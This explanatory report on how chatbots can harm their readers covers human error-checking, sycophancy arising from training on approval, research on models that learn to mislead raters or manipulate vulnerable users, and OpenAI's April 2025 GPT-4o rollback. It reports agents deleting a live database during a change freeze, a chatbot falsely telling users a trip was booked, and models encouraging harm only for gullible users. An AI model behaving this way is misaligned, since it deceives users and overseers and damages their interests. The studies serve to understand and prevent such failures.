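# Chatbot harms that act on the reader: delusion, dependence, persuasion and the limits of human checking

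## How chat put a person between the model and the world

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). That figure excludes rivals such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People ask chatbots for recipes, computer code and medical advice, and some use them for company or comfort. Estimates of how common that last use is range from 2% to 24%, according to *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026), an article by psychiatrists and AI researchers on chatbots and mental health.

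Much of what goes wrong in chatbot conversations is a wrong answer. Ordinarily, a person reads a reply and decides what to do with it, so they can discard a wrong answer if they spot it. In other cases, the harm is a change in what the reader believes or feels. For example, a user may grow surer of a delusion over weeks of agreement from a chatbot, or drop his friends for a companion chatbot.

### One turn of a chat

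A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the text that comes next. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A chatbot's model is pre-trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.

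In each turn of conversation, the user types a message. The software joins it to the earlier messages and replies, adds any standing instructions from the company, and feeds the whole to the model as one long text. If the tokens so far are x₁ to xₜ, the model computes p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this until it reaches a token that marks the end of the reply. Before the answer, many current systems use the same process to generate text that works through the problem, which researchers call a chain of thought.

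The model receives the earlier conversation as input each time it replies, so whatever the user wrote in the first hour, including mistaken beliefs, helps shape the replies in the third hour.

A chatbot's turn ends with text on a screen. It moves no money and changes no files, so the reply has no effect if the user closes the window without reading it. A chatbot with web access may have run a search along the way, but that changes almost nothing outside the conversation. On one philosophical account, even the meaning of the words depends on a second party. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) observes that characteristic features of chatbot talk depend on readers' willingness to give the text its ordinary meanings.

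### What the reader can do with a reply

A person who reads a chatbot's reply can ignore it, question it by asking for the reasoning or saying that something looks wrong, look the matter up elsewhere, or ask a colleague. She can also believe the reply and still decide not to act on it.

Chatbots have, for example, got drug doses wrong. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2025 comparison, gave three general-purpose chatbots realistic clinical cases and asked for the maximum safe dose of local anaesthetic. Most of the doses were unsafe by the study's strict rules, and the models still tended to go too high by its more lenient ones. Gemini's answers contained the fewest unsafe doses, but also the fewest specific recommendations. Those models are now old, but a wrong dose can still reach a patient in the same way.

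Suppose a drug has a maximum dose of 3 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a child who weighs 20 kg, the maximum is 3 × 20 = 60 mg. A nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum, and it answers 600 mg in a fluent, confident paragraph. She has prepared this drug before and the number looks absurd, so she redoes the multiplication and finds 60 mg in the hospital's drug reference. The model's answer was ten times too high, but the child was not harmed because the nurse caught the error before filling the syringe.

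A smaller error is harder to notice. If the reply gives 75 mg, a quarter too much, nothing looks wrong, and the nurse will catch it only if she checks numbers that look right, on a ward where three other people want her attention. *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China* (2026) reports interviews with 17 clinical nurses. The first worry for most was that a model might "sound convincing while actually being wrong", and those in neonatal intensive care named dosages and decimal points. *AI Tools for Teaching the Safe Administration of Medications in Nursing* (2026), a review, describes nurses as the last line of defence between error and harm. It also gives an estimate that one patient in twenty suffers harm from medication errors, with a quarter of those cases serious or fatal, so errors were already getting past nurses before anyone asked a chatbot about doses.

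The nurse gave the child what this report calls the *reader safeguard*, the protection that comes from a person reading a model's output and being able to reject it before it has any consequences. The term applies whether or not the person does reject the output.

Accounts differ on how often people check a chatbot's output. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) judged that most chatbot users had learned by then that the technology needs a fact-checker. Bengio and colleagues, however, cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages automation bias, a tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. Professionals can miss errors too. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report, priced at A$440,000, for a department of the Australian government. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.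 An academic outside the firm noticed the errors after the report was published.

### Agents that act without waiting for a reader

The Deloitte case comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly documented incidents that examines how failures change as AI systems do more on their own. In the older arrangement, a system retrieves, recommends or writes and the user judges each output. Wang and colleagues note that there, "acting on the world remained the user's own step". An AI agent, in the usual sense, is a model with tools attached, such as a web browser, a payment card or a programmer's command line, and software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, so it can act on the world itself.

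Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction between tools and agents before today's chatbots existed, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. *Tools versus agents* sets out his version. A tool calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given data D, and then summarises the result for the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes A. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which shows a route that the driver can follow or discard. The calculation, including any mistakes, can be identical in both cases, but with a tool a person sees A before it is carried out.

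In the nurse's case, an agent with access to the hospital's ordering system would enter the 600 mg order itself. If a later step happens to involve a person, such as someone giving the drug at the bedside, that person may still catch the mistake.

Ordinary consumers now have software of this kind. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI's Dots, which the company opened to its $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. A person still sometimes stands between the model and the world. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user bought has dropped in price by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that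 an approval step can become a rubber stamp.

Their incidents show what happens when that step is missing or comes too late. A journalist asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Another coding agent erased a company's database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. The researchers classified 60 incidents as failures that people could see but had no real chance to stop. In 54 of them, the system had high autonomy, meaning it took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or watched. These counts cover only incidents that got into public databases, so they do not measure how often each kind of failure happens.

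Writers on agents tend to contrast them strongly with chat. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a chatbot's factual error "merely misleading", whereas an agent's mistaken action can be irreversible. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes chat failures as visible and recoverable, since the user reads the output, notices the error and discards the response. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue more generally that risks to people grow as users cede control. All this seems right about eggs and databases, but the argument depends heavily on the user noticing the error, and the user would miss one like 75 mg.

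### Training on approval

A model fresh from pre-training continues text and is not yet much of an assistant, so developers train it further. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score sample replies or pick the better of two, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make replies like the highly rated ones more likely. Often a second model learns to predict people's choices and supplies the ratings in their place. In plain terms, this is *training on approval*. It did a great deal to make chatbots useful and polite. However, developers want replies that are accurate, fair and good for the user in the long run, while the algorithm receives something closer to a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Dohnány and colleagues call this gap proxy failure and compare it to treating citation counts as a measure of intellectual contribution. Where people give higher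 marks to replies that agree with them, training pushes the model towards agreement, a tendency known as sycophancy. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward answers that can be checked for correctness instead, but no such check exists for advice about a marriage.

### Misalignment and misaligned influence

An AI system is *misaligned* when its behaviour serves aims other than the ones its developers and users intended. An aim can be simply an outcome that the system's outputs tend to bring about across many different situations, without any feelings or conscious plan. The proxy gap is one source of misalignment, because a system trained towards the rating will depart from the developers' wishes wherever the rating differs from them.

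*Misaligned influence* is influence on people that serves an aim of the AI system which its developers and users did not intend. A clear case would be a model whose replies steadily nudged engineers towards giving it wider access when nobody had asked for that. When a fraudster uses a chatbot to write to his victims, the influence is not misaligned in this sense, because the aim is the fraudster's. Flattery that training produced by accident is a borderline case. It influences people in a way developers did not want, but it is doubtful whether a habit of pleasing the user amounts to an aim.

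The worry that a system could do harm through its reader alone goes back to the dispute over tools and agents. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky and denied that showing plans to a human is a simple safeguard. He borrowed an example from a commenter. Someone asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system picks its answer by predicting what will happen after the person reads it. It tells him, with great certainty, that he will soon die whatever he does. He despairs and takes his own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

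In both that story and the training of chatbots on approval, a process selects text by how a person responds to it. The system in the story, however, is an explicit planner with a model of its reader, and training on approval does not produce chatbots of that kind. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what is gained when a human approves a machine's suggestion.

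### What the reader may deserve credit for

Having a person between the model and the world evidently helps, since most wrong answers seem to lead to nothing that anyone reports. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users received one reply a week and one reply in a hundred contained an error, there would be 12 million wrong replies every week, and the true number is probably higher. In June 2026, the two public databases that Wang and colleagues searched held a total of 3,754 records, including duplicates, and those covered all kinds of AI systems.

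Chat's safety record is therefore plausibly due in part to readers catching errors. It is hard to say how large that part is, because many errors are too trivial to hurt anyone, companies train models to refuse some dangerous requests, and plenty of real harm never reaches a database. The errors readers catch also go unrecorded, since nobody files an incident report when a nurse rejects an obviously wrong dose of 600 mg.

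The credit also depends on the output leaving intact what the reader uses to check it. The nurse could test the number because reading it changed neither the drug reference nor her own sense of a normal dose. A man who asks a chatbot night after night whether his colleagues are plotting against him weighs each reply against his own sense of what is likely, but the earlier replies have been shifting that sense. He has the same ways out as the nurse but less and less reason to take them. This can happen without an AI agent. Of the 54 incidents that Wang and colleagues classed as unhealthy dependency, 49 involved systems with low autonomy, and they found that repeated conversation was enough to produce the emotional kind. How much protection a reader provides when the output acts on that reader is still an open question.

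## Outputs the reader can check and outputs that change the reader

The nurse who rejected a dose of 600 mg and the man who asks a chatbot whether his colleagues are plotting against him can both disbelieve what they read, but a wrong dose could harm a patient, whereas a wrong answer about the colleagues could harm the man reading it.

The reader is a *filter* when the output can do harm only if the reader accepts it and then acts on something else, such as a patient, a bank account or a company's server. The reader is a *target* when the harm is a change in the reader's own beliefs, feelings or attachments. We can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the harm would remain if the reader believed the text but did nothing. If the nurse believes the 600 mg dose is correct but goes off shift before preparing it, she has a false belief about one drug and the child is unharmed. If the man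 believes in the plot but does nothing about it, he is still frightened and still trusts his colleagues less.

Some text, such as a companion chatbot's "I missed you", makes no claim that anyone could believe. The question for such text is whether it would still harm a user who took it to heart but did nothing about it outside the chat.

### How people vet what they are told

The reader safeguard relies on abilities that people developed for dealing with one another. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that listening to others benefits us only if they do not mislead us too often, and that speakers' interests rarely match ours exactly. They conclude that people must have evolved a set of mental mechanisms to guard against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where we trust strangers not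 to collide with us but also watch where they are going, mostly without realizing it, and watch more closely when somebody looks careless or aggressive.

Part of this vigilance is judging whether the speaker is competent on the topic and means well. Doing that carefully for every speaker and subject takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. The other part is judging the content. To understand a remark, a listener has to recall a few related beliefs, and checking whether the remark is true against those beliefs takes little extra effort. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you must either doubt Lucy or give up your belief about Gil.

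Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, later argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool. According to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that interviewed him, people do not uncritically accept what they hear, even from a majority or a charismatic leader, and politicians, preachers and advertisers find mass persuasion very difficult. When people do accept a false idea, Mercier tends to blame the beliefs they checked it against more than the way they checked it.

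In *Truth Default Theory*, an outline of his own work, the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe one another unless something triggers suspicion, and that otherwise doubting does not occur to them. He thinks this default is good because most people are honest most of the time and communication could not function without it. But it also means that people believe a lie if nothing about it makes them suspicious.

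Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people sort true statements from lies. Levine reports in *When to believe lies* that they get 54% right on average, where guessing would give 50%. They also tend to believe what they are told, even when warned that some of the statements may be deceptive. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* breaks this figure down using Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, in which people correctly judged 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Being suspicious by nature does not seem to help much. Research discussed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* found that trusting people believe more of what they hear but are no worse overall at telling truth from lies.

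These results do not prove that belief is automatic. *Response*, Stel and van Dijk's (2021) reply to Levine, describes a rival theory in which people look for reliable cues and, when they find none, make an educated guess that the speaker is honest, since most speakers are.

Sperber and his colleagues also dispute the best-known experiment on the question. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if people accept a statement first and reject it afterwards. But learning that a Monishna is not a star has no consequences for anyone. When another team ran a similar experiment with statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father",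 the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and his colleagues add that people who become critical only when the circumstances call for it must already be monitoring those circumstances.

The two accounts differ less about someone reading a chatbot's replies than this dispute suggests. On both, people accept most of what they are told and start to doubt when something seems wrong. The 600 mg dose seemed wrong, but 75 mg would not have. A reply that confirms what the reader already suspects is the least likely to seem wrong. The stubbornness of Mercier's audiences is reassuring if the worry is that a chatbot will talk people out of their convictions, but much less so for the man at his desk, because the beliefs he checks a reply against include his suspicion.

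Chatbots also give people fewer reasons to be wary than human advisers do. A doctor who hesitates, or says she needs to look something up, gives her patient a reason to think again. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the psychologist Steven Shaw observes that an AI system sounds confident on every subject and rarely indicates that a subject is outside its expertise.

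### Three ways the check fails

Readers sometimes look at an output and miss an error in it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people deal with language models' mistakes, attributes this to plausible wording, mental shortcuts and the effort of checking.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved short puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

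In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. The *catch rate*, the share of bad outputs that the reader notices and does not believe or act on, was about 20%.

That number probably exaggerates the chatbot's influence. People who worked without it got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so many of those who followed a wrong answer would have reached it unaided. The change in accuracy is a fairer measure. Accuracy fell from 45.8% to 31.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong and rose to 71.0% where it was right. The experiment also cannot cleanly separate people who examined the answer and missed the mistake from people who never examined it. Shaw and Nave think the second group is important and call its behaviour cognitive surrender. A nurse who has prepared a drug many times would presumably do better than a volunteer facing a trick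 question. Still, the wrong answers resembled ordinary chatbot errors, fluent, confidently worded and supported by a reason, and participants followed four in five of them despite being free to reject them.

In the third experiment, the researchers paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. Those participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants.

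In other cases, an output affects the reader without any check. A widower types good night to a companion chatbot, and it replies that it will be thinking of him. He may know that it is a program and won't think of him, but the message can comfort him anyway, and he may look forward to the next one. Epistemic vigilance is a defence against misinformation, and he has not been misinformed about anything he cares about. He can close the app, but spotting an error would not help him decide how to spend his evenings. A catch rate for such messages hardly makes sense, and the lack of a check does not mean that they are bad for him.

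An output can also weaken the reader's later checks. The replies about the plot did this by shifting the man's sense of what is likely. Trust built up over weeks of pleasant and apparently correct replies can weaken those checks too.

Some evidence suggests that people judge the limits of their own knowledge differently when an answer is available. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions and a model that nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people without the AI declined 44% of the time, and people who could ask it declined 3%. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence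 from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

Financial stakes changed this only a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question, those with access to the AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. Those without access declined 41% of the time under the same stakes. The pattern was much the same when the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it.

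Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. They had some reason to expect an AI system to know about films, and the three stronger models the researchers tested were often correct on all but the hardest question. The experiments show that the presence of an answer can nearly stop people from checking whether they know enough to answer. They do not show the effect building up in one person over weeks, which is what the man at his desk would need to worry about.

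### The arithmetic of a falling catch rate

When the reader is a filter, a simple formula gives the rate of harm. Let *b* be the share of outputs that are bad and *c* the catch rate. If every bad output that the reader misses does harm, then

harm = *b* × (1 − *c*).

The numbers from here on are illustrative. If one output in a hundred is bad and the reader catches 90% of the bad ones, one output in a thousand leads to harm (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the reader catches only 20%, close to the rate in the puzzle experiment, eight in a thousand do.

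The formula treats *b* and *c* as separate quantities. That is reasonable for the nurse and her drug reference. Now suppose that each exposure to the chatbot's output lowers the catch rate by a twentieth of its current value. After *n* exposures the catch rate is

*c*ₙ = 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ.

The reader catches 90% of bad outputs at first, about 54% after 10 exposures, and about 32% after 20. If the model's rate of bad outputs stays at one in a hundred, harm rises from one in a thousand outputs to nearly seven in a thousand.

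A better model would not necessarily make up for the falling catch rate. If developers halved the share of bad outputs to one in two hundred while the catch rate fell to 32%, about 3.4 harmful outputs per thousand would go uncaught (0.005 × 0.68), still more than three times the starting figure. A test that shows each volunteer a single bad answer would miss this decline, because it measures only the initial 90% catch rate.

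Nobody has measured a steady fall of a twentieth, and a catch rate can also rise. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback after each puzzle, together with payment, roughly doubled it. Without feedback, people seemed to learn little from the chatbot's mistakes. In the first experiment, participants' confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers they received went up. So whether the catch rate rises or falls probably depends on how soon something outside the chat corrects the reader. A nurse can look up a dose in a minute, but the man's suspicions about his colleagues may go uncorrected for months, particularly if he has stopped talking to them.

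When the reader is a target, the formula also omits harm to the reader's beliefs, because it includes harm only after a missed output leads to an action. The man at his desk is harmed by his growing belief in the plot, which also lowers his catch rate for the next reply.

### Five cases

A programmer asks a chatbot for a login page, and it writes code that passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so an attacker could type commands of his own. Even if the programmer believes the code is safe, it harms nobody unless it is used, so she has a chance to reject it first. She may well miss the flaw, but a colleague or a scanning program can inspect the same code later, and nothing in it makes them worse at finding flaws.

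Suppose a woman wants to put her savings into a bakery, and a chatbot flatters her by calling her business plan exceptional. The praise can lose her money only if she acts on it, so for the financial loss she is a filter. But it may also inflate her view of her own judgement and lead her to give less weight to her accountant's objections the following week, and for that harm she is a target. Because one reply can do both, the test has to be applied to each harm separately.

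**Encouragement of self-harm.** Someone in despair tells a chatbot that life is not worth living, and it agrees. This reader is a target, because any act would fall on the reader, whereas a filter's acceptance leads to action on something else. The deeper hopelessness would also remain even if the reader did nothing. Applying the test only to physical injury would misleadingly suggest a filter, since injury requires an act. The text also affects the judgement the reader would need to reject it. Yudkowsky's despairing patient is a target in the same way.

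A man asks a chatbot about his pension, and it shows him, with correct figures, that fees will take a quarter of it. This persuades him that the fund he had thought was good is not. His new belief would remain even if he never acted on it, as a delusion would, yet it is hard to see what harm the chatbot has done him. The test can show where a harm lies, but someone must first establish that there is one.

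A safeguard that depends on a reader works only if that reader would want to stop the harm. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for an email that appears to come from a bank, reads the draft and sends it to a pensioner. He could have rejected the draft, but he wanted the harm, so his reading protected no one. The pensioner also reads the email, and she is a filter for the theft because, even if she believes it, her money stays in her account unless she acts. If the fraudster writes instead that her grandson is in prison, she is also a target, because the email will frighten her whether or not she pays.

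### When a change in the reader is harmful

The pension case shows that being changed is not in itself harmful. Teachers and good friends change people, and a chatbot that could never change anyone's mind would be useless for learning.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, gives one account of what more is needed. On this account, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A change in behaviour is not enough by itself, nor is deferring to someone else or losing a skill such as navigating by the stars when a satellite system does the job. By this standard, the man with the pension has gained because his beliefs are now more accurate, while the man who believes in a plot has lost if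 there is no plot.

Value judgements are harder to assess. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She has the facts right, but a chatbot pressures her, without her realising it, to put economic needs ahead of the environment. This can happen even if the chatbot says nothing false.

The account does not obviously cover attachment. The widower may believe nothing false and may sincerely value his nightly conversations. But if they gradually replace his friends and he grows lonelier, something has gone wrong. A full standard also has to include the person's wellbeing and relationships. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) come nearer to this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, where they define outcome harm as a change in belief or behaviour that works against the person's own interests. They also recognise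 process harm, which occurs when manipulation tries to bypass a person's ability to reason, even if the attempt fails. On that view, a reader who sees through a manipulative message has still been wronged, even though the reader's checking worked.

A change in a reader's mind is harmful, then, if it leaves the reader with less accurate beliefs about things that matter, values that are not really the reader's own, or a worse life. If the change came about through manipulation, that is an additional wrong. This standard is hard to apply because the obvious person to ask is the one who has changed. The man who believes in the plot and the man with the pension may both say that the chatbot helped them see the truth. To tell them apart, somebody has to look outside the conversation, at what the colleagues are doing and what the fund charges.

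## Training on approval and the tendency to agree with the reader

The man who believes in a plot and the man who has learned about his pension fees would probably both give the chatbot a thumbs up. Developers use ratings like these to train the next version of a chatbot. The people who rate replies are readers too, so readers influence which replies a chatbot gives as well as catching bad ones when they appear. If raters miss a certain kind of error or enjoy a kind of flattery, training can make it more common.

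### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training a chatbot on human ratings can make it sycophantic even if nobody at the company wants that. Sycophancy includes praise and validation as well as agreement beyond what the facts support. Suppose a user writes that her sister was wrong to be upset about a forgotten birthday. One reply agrees with her, and another suggests asking the sister how she felt. A rater picks the reply that seems better. A second model, called a preference model, learns from many thousands of such choices to score replies in place of human raters, and training favours the replies that score highly. If raters pick the agreeing reply even slightly more often when the two are otherwise equally good, that is enough to encourage sycophancy.

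A little algebra shows how slight that preference can be. Let *p* be the probability that a rater picks the agreeing reply over an equally good one that disagrees. A standard preference model turns this into a difference in scores of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Training then pushes the chatbot towards higher scores, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to its starting point. If training runs to its optimum, the odds of an agreeing reply against a disagreeing one become

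new odds = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β).

Suppose *p* is 0.56 and the model starts out agreeing half the time. With a strong penalty (β = 1), it ends up agreeing 56% of the time, matching the raters. With a weak penalty (β = 0.1), the odds of agreement rise about elevenfold and it agrees 92% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real replies differ in many ways at once and training rarely reaches the optimum. But a preference too small for raters to notice in themselves can become a strong tendency in the model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and proposes a change to training that stops agreement from rising while otherwise staying as close as possible to the usual result.

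Training on approval also affects ordinary errors. Suppose 10 replies in 100 are wrong and readers catch 8 of them, so 2 do harm. Developers then train the model on the ratings of similar readers, and training replaces every error those readers would have caught with a correct answer. Only 2 replies in 100 are now wrong, but the same 2 still do harm, because training removed only the errors that readers were already catching. If training instead makes some of the obvious errors convincing, harm increases.

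### What raters rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that this happens in real products. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. They also gave way under very mild pressure. When the user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

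To find out whether raters were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data. A language model labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which reply the rater had picked. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points (hence the 56% above). Raters also favoured truthful replies, but when the user is wrong, a reply can't be truthful and also agree with them.

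The researchers therefore wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. The preference model behind Claude 2 chose a persuasive sycophantic reply over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured a correction that explained the user's mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the misconceptions, which should have made them better judges than the user, though they could not look anything up. The sycophantic replies were also unusually good, since the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

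Training on approval explains only part of sycophancy. Some forms of it increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before then, so pre-training and imitation of example answers probably contributed. When researchers used the preference model from that training to pick the best of several replies, two forms of sycophancy decreased.

### Errors that became harder to see

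In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People experienced in this kind of reading had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other task, students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program written by a model and could run their own tests on it. The researchers paid more for correct judgements.

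Training raised approval in every case but barely changed how often the models were right. The researchers also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The catch rate is 100% minus that figure, and it counts "unsure" as a catch.

| Task and source of the training scores | Rise in approval | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
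|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scores learned from careful human judgements | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, scores learned from public votes on chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, scores based on two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, the model's arguments led people to catch fewer than half of the wrong answers in the reading task, which is worse than guessing. The trained model invented more believable evidence, including statistics in one case, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain why they missed the faults. When the researchers trained models on correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far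 less often.

The catch rate fell here because training had changed the text, while the readers stayed the same. In the earlier arithmetic, it fell because exposure to the chatbot wore down the reader's judgement. Both could happen to the same person. The experiment was limited, however, because the models were small even by 2024 standards, people worked under time pressure, and the programming scores only simulated a human rater's habit of trying a few easy tests. It also measured whether a model could seem right about a passage or a program, not whether it agreed with the reader's own opinions.

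### Learning which users to mislead

A user who rates his own chat may have revealed a great deal about himself to the model, which knows nothing about a hired rater who, as is usual, judges other people's chats. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn from users' ratings of their own chats in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models.

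In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by things like drugs, violence or theft, some of whom would approve of a reply that encouraged them. The chatbot gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful behaviour. The researchers then changed the setup so that only 2% of users would approve of such encouragement, and gave those users background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encouraged only them, while still giving everyone else good advice. It also learned to target them when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

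This targeting is hard to detect. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding conventional safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot's booking tool kept failing. Unfiltered training had taught the chatbot to tell users falsely that their trip was booked. Filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

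The study involved no real people, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings, in which a user does something harmful and has a good experience, is unrealistic. We therefore cannot infer from it how often commercial chatbots behave like this. It does show that a model can learn to manipulate a small minority of users without any developer intending it, because doing so maximises its ratings. Average satisfaction would still be high, since most users would get good advice and the rest would be pleased with the bad advice they got.

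### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their study, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

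The update combined several changes to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, including how it used memory, newer data and user feedback. OpenAI already trained its models on a mixture of reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked it. One of the changes added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from that of the other changes.

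Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch said this one felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had already discussed it as a risk in GPT-4o. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite some testers' concerns.

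The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered its users, and OpenAI reported that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, staff could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The public had also noticed. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, called the chatbot's new personality "a big story" and had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about it.

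OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and would hold back a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also admitted it had not fully realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

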